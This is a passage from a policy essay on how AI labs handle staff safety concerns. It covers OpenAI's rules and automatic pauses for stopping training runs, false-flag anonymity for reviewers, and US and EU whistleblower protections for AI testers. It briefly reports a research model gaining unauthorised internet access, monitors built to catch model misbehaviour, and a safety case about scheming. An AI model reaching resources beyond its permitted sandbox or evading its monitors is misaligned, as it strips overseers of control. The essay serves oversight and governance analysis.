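None of these companies publishes how many concerns its staff raise, how long it takes to answer them, or how often a concern changes a decision, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. The number of concerns that delayed a release would be particularly informative. A company could publish that number without revealing who complained or what about, at least if it combined a year's reports into one figure.

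### OpenAI's rules for stopping a training run

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. On September 28 it went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any such run on its most advanced models continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

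*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. The training team first explains how it will keep the model from learning bad behaviour, confine it to a sealed environment, and monitor it. A different team member then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must reply. Finally, the case goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

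The dissent report is the most promising part for reviewers because it makes finding fault an assigned task, whereas a person who objects just before a deadline has normally chosen to be difficult. A report with no criticisms would look like poor work. The leaders also see the objections in writing before they decide, which makes it harder for a manager to soften the objections.

The quality of the dissent depends on how much time its author gets. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case suggests how long a thorough critique takes. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of work for one person. They challenged a central premise, that a model would need exceptional skill at acting covertly to do severe harm, by finding ordinary accidents that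 had done such harm without any covert action. In 2012, for instance, a faulty software update cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A colleague with two days to write a dissent report might catch a missing test, but would be less likely to overturn a premise that everyone on the project shares.

OpenAI also wants performance reviews for the leaders responsible for a training run to include accountability for the safety case and for the response to any incident. This gives them a personal reason to take both seriously. But it could discourage them from classifying an event as an incident, and the same reviews presumably reward them for producing better models on time. It would help to score leaders on whether they reported and handled problems properly instead of on how few they had.

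### Automatic pauses and wider use

Automatic pauses depend less on anyone's courage. Under the September guidelines, training stops if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This shifts the burden of justification from whoever wants to stop an expensive run, where it usually falls, to whoever wants to continue it. That makes stopping much easier for a junior employee on duty overnight.

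Staff can defeat the rule by acknowledging alerts without examining them. The guidelines call for monitors that miss few known kinds of misbehaviour, and such sensitive monitors tend to produce many false alarms. If 50 alerts arrive on a shift and 49 are harmless, people may start clicking "acknowledge" just to keep the run going. Requiring a written reason for each acknowledgement, and having someone outside the training team check a sample, would make the habit easier to detect.

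OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out the company's stop orders. The system connects to every job in which a research model produces output, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the output stops too. This is a sound design because a fault in the safety system can't leave a model running with no way to stop it.

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop a job. In the training run that David Robinson described, staff intervened by hand two and a half hours after the alert, and almost all of that time may have passed before they noticed it and decided what to do. How much the automatic pause can shorten this delay depends on the time limit for answering an alert. A ten-minute limit would have stopped that run more than two hours earlier if nobody had acknowledged the alert.

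In November OpenAI divided its safeguards into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a model has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. During training the model has no internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring shows that the model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

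The review before staff use is a useful addition because Hobbhahn and others have warned that a model can do harm long before its release. It also happens before customers are waiting for the model, so a delay should be less disruptive. But engineers may want to use the new model to help finish the next one, so the internal release may also have a deadline.

OpenAI used its power to stop when it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the pause on the same day as its new guidelines. An 11-day halt is expensive and shows that management can stop a run after a visible failure, but not whether one leader, acting on a colleague's doubts, would veto a run that the others wanted.

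### Who appoints and pays the people with a veto

OpenAI appoints and pays the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and can remove them. They are also likely to hold its shares or options, which may lose value when an important model is late. The research leaders may also have to judge a safety case for a run they are responsible for. Their vetoes help when one of them spots a mistake, but don't make the decision independent of the company.

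Giving each leader a veto is better than a majority vote. If each of three leaders had an even chance of recognising a dangerous run, and they judged independently, at least one would object 87.5% of the time, while a majority would object only half the time. But leaders who read the same safety case and want the same launch won't judge independently, and if they always agreed, three vetoes would be no better than one. Giving a veto to someone with a different employer and different information would therefore add more protection than giving one to a fourth executive.

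OpenAI's board has a four-person Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release, according to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads it. He has a university career to go back to and doesn't run a product team. He would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it approves everything it reviews.

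The September guidelines would give this committee access to the safety cases and give auditors enough access to check them. A reviewer's dissent could then reach people outside the management chain. It would reach them more reliably if the dissent report went to the committee automatically, without anyone having to decide to escalate it.

The leaders' vetoes cover training runs, but launch dates put the most pressure on release decisions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations on those decisions. The reviewers themselves cannot stop a training run or a release. OpenAI can also change any of these rules, which it was still introducing when it published them and expects to revise.

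OpenAI promises to publish the conclusions of its investigations into serious incidents. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues from OpenAI's record that such promises aren't enough. The company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Koch co-leads AIWI and campaigns for stronger protection, but the timing of these disclosures can be checked, and it is a good reason to put the publication deadline in a rule that OpenAI can't waive.

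### Evidence on internal reporting in other industries

AI companies publish too little for anyone to measure whether their reporting channels work, so the best evidence comes from elsewhere. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies, using data from a firm that runs reporting hotlines. Companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less.

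In a 2018 summary for *Harvard Business Review*, Welch and Stubben wrote that a company with one standard deviation more reports than another had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one with more reports than five-sixths of the others. The result contradicts the common view that many complaints mean a badly run company.

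The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage staff to speak and break fewer laws, in which case good management would explain both the additional reports and the fewer lawsuits. The reports also mostly concerned ordinary workplace and business matters, such as harassment or accounting, where an investigator can usually establish what happened. An investigator may not be able to settle a disagreement about whether a model is safe enough to release. The study is a reason to worry about an AI company with almost no reports, but not a reason to expect 20% fewer accidents from one with many.

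Staff usually try internal channels before going outside. About three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had done so, according to *Call on AI companies*, an appeal to publish whistleblowing policies. The figure leaves out people whose company fixed the problem, but it does show that outside disclosure often means an internal channel has failed.

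AIWI warns that internal reporting can be dangerous, citing research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The risk is real, but this percentage doesn't show whether internal or external reporting is safer. If 95% of all whistleblowers start internally, they would make up about 95% of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

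### Hiding who spoke by adding false flags

Anonymity is weak protection in a small team. The Integrity Line may conceal a tester's name, but if the report mentions a result that only three people have seen, the manager can guess who filed it. The manager can also pick up clues from how the company responds.

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel (2019) model a wrongdoer who threatens to punish a witness for speaking up. If the authorities step in only after a report, then when they step in, the wrongdoer knows the witness talked, and the threat works. So the authorities must sometimes step in without a report. In an AI company, the board might reopen one safety case in ten at random, so a reopened case would no longer prove someone had complained.

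The same idea can protect people who answer a survey. Suppose a company asks 20 reviewers before a launch whether they have a serious concern about it. Software records every "concern" unchanged, but changes each "no concern" to "concern" with a probability of 0.2. Nobody, including the board, can see which answers the software changed. A reviewer with a "concern" next to their name can truthfully say that the software may have put it there.

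The board can still estimate how many concerns are genuine. If x reviewers have one, the other 20 − x produce an average of 0.2(20 − x) false flags. If eight flags appear in total, the estimate solves

x + 0.2(20 − x) = 8

The left side simplifies to 0.8x + 4, so 0.8x = 4 and x = 5. About five of the eight flags are genuine, and three are false.

How well each reviewer is protected depends on how strongly a flag points to a real concern. A reviewer with a concern always gets a flag, and one without a concern gets a flag a fifth of the time, so a flag multiplies the odds of a concern by five. Suppose a manager initially thought there was a 10% chance that a reviewer would object, which is odds of one to nine. After the manager sees a flag, the odds rise to five to nine, or a 36% chance, so a manager who retaliated would more likely than not be punishing someone who had raised no concern.

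Added flags protect a known critic of the launch much less than a quiet colleague, because the manager already suspects the critic. If the manager's suspicion was 50% beforehand, a flag raises it to 83%. Hiding the names and giving the board only the total would protect both, but reviewers would then have to trust the people who run the survey. Added flags partly protect reviewers even if the list of names leaks.

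The number of false flags varies by chance, so if the estimate is five concerns, the true number could easily be two or eight. More false flags give better protection but make the count less accurate.

| Chance that "no concern" becomes "concern" | A flag multiplies the odds of a genuine concern by | Typical error in the estimate, if five of 20 have a concern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 reviewers |
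| 0.2 | 5 | 1.9 reviewers |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 reviewers |

Suppose the board delays a launch whenever it sees eight or more flags. With a probability of 0.2, it would delay only about 3% of launches that no reviewer had concerns about. But if five reviewers had concerns, it would delay the launch only about 60% of the time. If only one of the 20 reviewers had found a serious fault, the number of flags would usually be about the same as if none had.

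Some evidence suggests that people speak more freely under this kind of protection. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested it in phone surveys of workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. When workers answered directly, 1.8% reported sexual harassment. When the researchers added complaints at random and then corrected for them, the share was almost four times as high. Reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45%. AI testers may respond differently, but they too have to weigh the usefulness of an honest answer against what a manager might do with it.

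False flags suit a yes-or-no question on which many reviewers have an opinion, such as whether they had enough time to test the model. They don't work for reporting a specific fault. A tester who has found a way to make the model help with a weapon has to describe the method, and the description may identify them. Questioning everyone who raised a flag would also undo much of the protection, because those with a genuine concern would have something specific to report. So a company would still need a confidential channel for specific faults, and it would have to promise in advance that a high number of flags leads to a longer review for everyone rather than a search for the people who objected.

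## Laws that protect AI reviewers' reports and time

An AI company can't remove legal protections for people who report AI dangers by rewriting its internal rules on raising concerns. New protections took effect in California in January 2026 and in the European Union that August, and members of Congress have proposed three versions of a federal law. Whether a report is a protected disclosure, for which the law forbids retaliation, depends on who made it, what it was about and who received it.

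Suppose a tester gets four days with a new model and thinks it needs four weeks. The tester tells a regulator that the company has not tested the model adequately, reveals nothing else confidential, and loses their job three weeks later. Most of these laws pose a particular difficulty for this tester, who can't point to a danger in the model because they ran out of time to look for one.

### What SB 53 protects

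California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations or have started to. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Others may have done so without announcing it.

The main protection is for a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm after someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A tester who looks for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies. Courts may have to decide how broadly the definition applies. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include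 anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might leave out part of the safety team.

A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

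These thresholds are very high. LawAI points out that a danger of 49 deaths would not seem to qualify, and that hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not either. An employee who had predicted the Hugging Face break-in exactly would have been describing an autonomous cyberattack, but would have struggled to show that it could cause a billion dollars of damage. The tester who had four days would also struggle to meet the thresholds, because too little testing is a good reason to be unsure what a model can do but isn't evidence that it could kill 50 people.

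The tester's second option is to report that the company has broken SB 53's other rules. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially misleading statements about it. If the framework promises thorough testing before each release, four days of testing may be a breach. A system card that presents a rushed test as comprehensive may also be a breach. But SB 53 sets no minimum testing time. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to state how many days anyone had for testing. The tester's protection therefore depends on how specific the company's promises are, which gives the company a reason to keep them vague.

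California's older whistleblower law also protects employees outside the covered group who report breaches. It applies to reports of lawbreaking made to a government agency or to someone at the company with the authority to act on them, but not to reports of dangers that break no law.

SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators, so the law would not have protected Korbak and Balesni, two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, for their contacts with outside safety organisations, even if they had discussed only a catastrophic risk.

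### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The person who reports gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report.

This goes further than OpenAI's policy on safety concerns, though monthly updates are too slow to help just before a launch. The quarterly report to directors is more useful when a company repeatedly rushes reviews, since a board that sees the same complaint before three launches in a row can't easily dismiss it as one person's opinion.

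LawAI found that SB 53 lets an employee use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a breach, but protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. A tester with a sincere but poorly founded belief could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if a manager worked out who they were and retaliated.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary, without names, of the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. This may give outsiders a first idea of how often reviewers report to the state.

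### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53 protects only employees. LawAI considers this a serious gap because developers often hire contractors to attack models and evaluate their safety. A contractor who has worked full time for one company for years might persuade a court that they are an employee, but few would want to rely on that argument when deciding whether to report.

SB 53 doesn't protect people who work for an outside evaluator from retaliation by the developer for making a report or helping a government investigation. If the developer responds by withholding its next model from the evaluator, SB 53 doesn't treat that as retaliation.

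### Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

Employers seldom put in writing that they are dismissing someone for a report, so a case often depends on who has to prove what. In many employment claims, the employee must show that they would probably have kept the job without the report. Under SB 53, the employee has to show only that the report was a "contributing factor", meaning it played some part. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

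The difference can decide a case. Suppose the four-day tester had also missed several deadlines, and the court sees a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed them for that alone. Under the ordinary rule, the tester loses because there is only a 40% chance that the report made the difference. Under SB 53, an email in which a manager complains about the report may be enough to show that it contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the tester anyway. No statute gives that standard a number, but lawyers often put it at around 75%, so the company would lose at 60%.

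California also presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity, unless the employer shows otherwise. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to copy this rule. It would help a tester who was dismissed three weeks after making a report, though an employer could avoid it by waiting until day 91. The presumption comes from the state's general labour law, so it most clearly covers reports of lawbreaking. Whether it covers reports of danger under SB 53 is less clear.

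A lawsuit can take years, and the model will have shipped long before it ends. SB 53 therefore lets the employee ask for a temporary court order, such as one returning them to work, if they can show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge has to consider the chilling effect on colleagues, which an unexplained dismissal causes. The order stays in force during an appeal and protects the tester's job, but it doesn't delay the release.

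An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover damages and legal fees. California's own penalty is at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that would be up to $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum for an act of retaliation.

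A protected report may achieve little. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to require them to change anything.

### New York's general law

New York's RAISE Act regulates the most advanced AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts had whistleblower protections, but the final version has none.

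A tester in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, which is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It covers individual contractors as well as employees. It also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, and LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough.

But section 740 might not protect the four-day tester. Before going to a public body, a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer about the problem and give it a reasonable chance to fix it. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger and cases where the worker reasonably believes that a supervisor already knows and won't act. A tester who went straight to the regulator would have to fit one of the exceptions. One who had first emailed a manager to ask for more time would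 be in a much stronger position.

### Three federal proposals

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a US Senate bill that Chuck Grassley introduced with co-sponsors from both parties, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the country. It would cover reports to a regulator, the Attorney General, law enforcement, a member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act. The reports could be about breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or any "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

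The danger test comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have applied it for decades. It has no threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the Hugging Face break-in to argue for this test. They say an employee who saw such a danger coming should be able to warn the government without first finding a law the company had broken.

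Gitau and colleagues, who work for or with two groups that support the bill, object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They think an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. In the case of the tester who had four days, the company might point to extra monitoring after launch. But the phrase could occasionally help a reviewer. If a company already knows that its model may be good at hacking, cutting short the hacking tests is arguably a failure to respond appropriately.

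The bill has the same contributing-factor test as SB 53, borrowed from an aviation whistleblower law. The tester would complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. A company could not enforce a contract requiring private arbitration first, where the public would be less likely to hear of the dispute. A tester who read only the bill might overlook the 90-day deadline for the initial complaint, because it appears in the aviation procedures the bill adopts, while the bill itself allows years for going to court.

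A tester who won a case under the bill would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The amount of back pay depends on whether lost pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a tester on $500,000, half of it in equity, is out of work for a year, double back pay comes to $1 million if equity counts and $500,000 if it doesn't. Courts have not settled whether it counts, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity.

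Money also does little to help a reviewer who has to leave the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, but may have to wait 180 days before going to court. Gitau and colleagues recommend letting such workers stay and work while their complaint is pending.

The bill has the same gap for outside evaluators as SB 53. It defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and METR accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under it, many because the worker's formal employer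 was a private subsidiary. Congress widened the law in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers contractors' employees.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The original bill already covered contractors, though Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added them. According to the Congressional Record on GovInfo, the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means senators could bring it up later but had not yet debated it.

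The third proposal is *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the US House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers the same workers as Grassley's bill and offers the same remedies, but it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. It covers reports of danger through a cross-reference to the federal employees' law, and a court might doubt that that law's wording applies to a private company's tester. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office mentions only reports of violations.

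The draft would partly make up for this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a tester could report a breach as a federal violation. Grassley's bill does not include this requirement.

None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Grassley's bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025, and the House text was still a draft in August 2026. Any bill that this Congress does not pass before it ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

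### Europe's whistleblower rules

The European Union has protected people who report breaches of certain EU laws since it adopted a directive on whistleblowers in 2019. In August 2026 it extended that protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, and people who work for a company's subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. SB 53 doesn't cover relatives, though LawAI notes that both members of a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco Bay Area.

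The directive can also protect an organisation connected with the person who reports. If an evaluator's employee reported a developer to a regulator and the developer responded by cancelling the evaluator's contract, that could count as retaliation. It is less clear whether refusing the evaluator access to the next model would count, but none of the American laws or bills comes as close to protecting an evaluator from losing access.

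The burden of proof favours the tester more than it does in the United States. Once a tester shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds for its actions. The tester must also have had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true.

In some cases the directive also protects people who go public. Grassley's bill doesn't mention public disclosure, and Gitau and colleagues want it to follow the European approach.

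In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models. People can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Gitau and colleagues describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI.

### Laws on testing time

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies may sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code's guideline for most evaluations is 20 business days. A tester who gets four days can point out that this is a fifth of the published guideline. Testers in America have no such published figure to compare with their own.

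The figure isn't binding, though, and a developer can argue that it met the Act's requirements another way or that a particular test needed less time. The code also calls on signatories not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks from their models.

A tester's legal protection depends on where they work. The directive protects a tester in Dublin who reports a four-day test to the AI Office. A colleague in San Francisco can send the same report through the same tool, but SB 53 doesn't list a European regulator among the bodies to which an employee may safely report. The directive takes effect through the employment laws of EU countries, which may not apply to a Californian contract. Europe has the clearest standard for testing time, but many of the people who could report a breach of it work in California.

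In the United States, opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have given federal reviewers 45 days' access to a model before its release. If those are calendar days, reviewers would have had about 32 working days. Such a rule has to specify which version reviewers get, because otherwise a developer could hand over an early checkpoint on day one and the finished model on day 44.

*The Great American AI Act* would protect outside reviewers' time less directly. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor to check twice a year whether they follow their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate. The auditor would get timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to describe any material limit on that access in its report. Refusing access could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The audits would follow their own timetable, so a launch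 date could not shorten them. But the draft's audit section doesn't require a developer to wait for an audit before releasing a model, and the developer would choose and pay its auditor.

### The four-day tester's claim under each law

The table sets out the claim if the tester works directly for a large developer. The two federal texts are proposals.

| Law | Who else it covers | What the tester must show | What the tester could recover |
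|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Other employees who handle serious risks | Reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, and that the report contributed to the dismissal | Damages, legal fees and a temporary court order |
| New York's section 740 | Individual contractors | Reasonable belief in a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger, normally after telling the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages |
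| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Contractors | Reasonable belief in a federal breach or a failure to respond to a danger, and that the report contributed | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
| Great American AI Act | Contractors | Reasonable belief in a federal breach, or possibly a danger, and that the report contributed | The same as in the row above |
| EU directive | Contractors, suppliers' staff, relatives and connected organisations | Reasonable grounds to believe in a breach of the AI Act, a protected report and a harm that followed | Compensation and interim relief under national law |

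The tester would probably have the best claim in an EU country, because of the 20-day figure and the presumption of retaliation. In California, the outcome could depend on the report's wording. "The company's framework promises a full test for biological risks before release, and we did not finish one" describes a possible breach of SB 53, whereas "Four days was not enough" describes neither a breach nor a catastrophic danger. The tester could also attach the framework, which is public. A reviewer would benefit from seeing a lawyer before writing to the regulator.

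### Objections and replies

Industry opponents of SB 53 included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, but Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

**Trade secrets.** A safety report may describe an unreleased model, and a leak from a regulator's office could do as much damage as one from the company. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets before they pass a report on. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act", so a company might argue that the bill does not protect a tester who reveals trade secrets to report such a danger. Congress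 could close this gap by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

**Unfounded reports.** An employee who expects to lose their job could file a weak report to make dismissal harder. The contributing-factor test and the 90-day presumption both increase this risk. But the employee needs a reasonable basis for the report, and an employer with earlier records of poor work has a good chance of proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The EU directive also requires countries to penalise people who knowingly report false information. A mistaken but reasonable report is still protected, and should be, because a tester who has four days to test a system will sometimes be wrong. Regulators still need people who can tell a good report from a bad one, and LawAI urges California to build that expertise.

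A minimum testing time can delay a release, though protecting reviewers' reports doesn't. At OpenAI's pace of launches while David Robinson worked there, four weeks of testing would take up more than a quarter of the time between launches. People who would benefit from a better model would have to wait for it. Starting tests during training would shorten the wait, and METR's early access to GPT-5 suggests that a testing window of about four weeks is possible on a commercial schedule.

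For three years, the House draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that these would include the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. Supporters argue that one national standard would reduce fragmentation and help innovation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft has drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

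The argument about fragmentation applies much more strongly to technical rules than to whistleblower rules. Two states might demand different incident reports on different deadlines, but a company can obey every state's ban on retaliation by not retaliating against anyone. Differences between laws are harder on reviewers, because three testers on one team, in San Francisco, New York and Dublin, could make the same report about the same model and have three different sets of rights.

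The draft would leave general laws in force, including New York's section 740 and California's older whistleblower law. SB 53's whistleblower rules might not stay in force, because they apply specifically to AI developers. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would raise leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard. That is true for contractors, who would gain protection that California doesn't give them. But the draft's whistleblower section doesn't include an anonymous channel, monthly updates or a quarterly report to directors, so a covered employee in California could lose all three.
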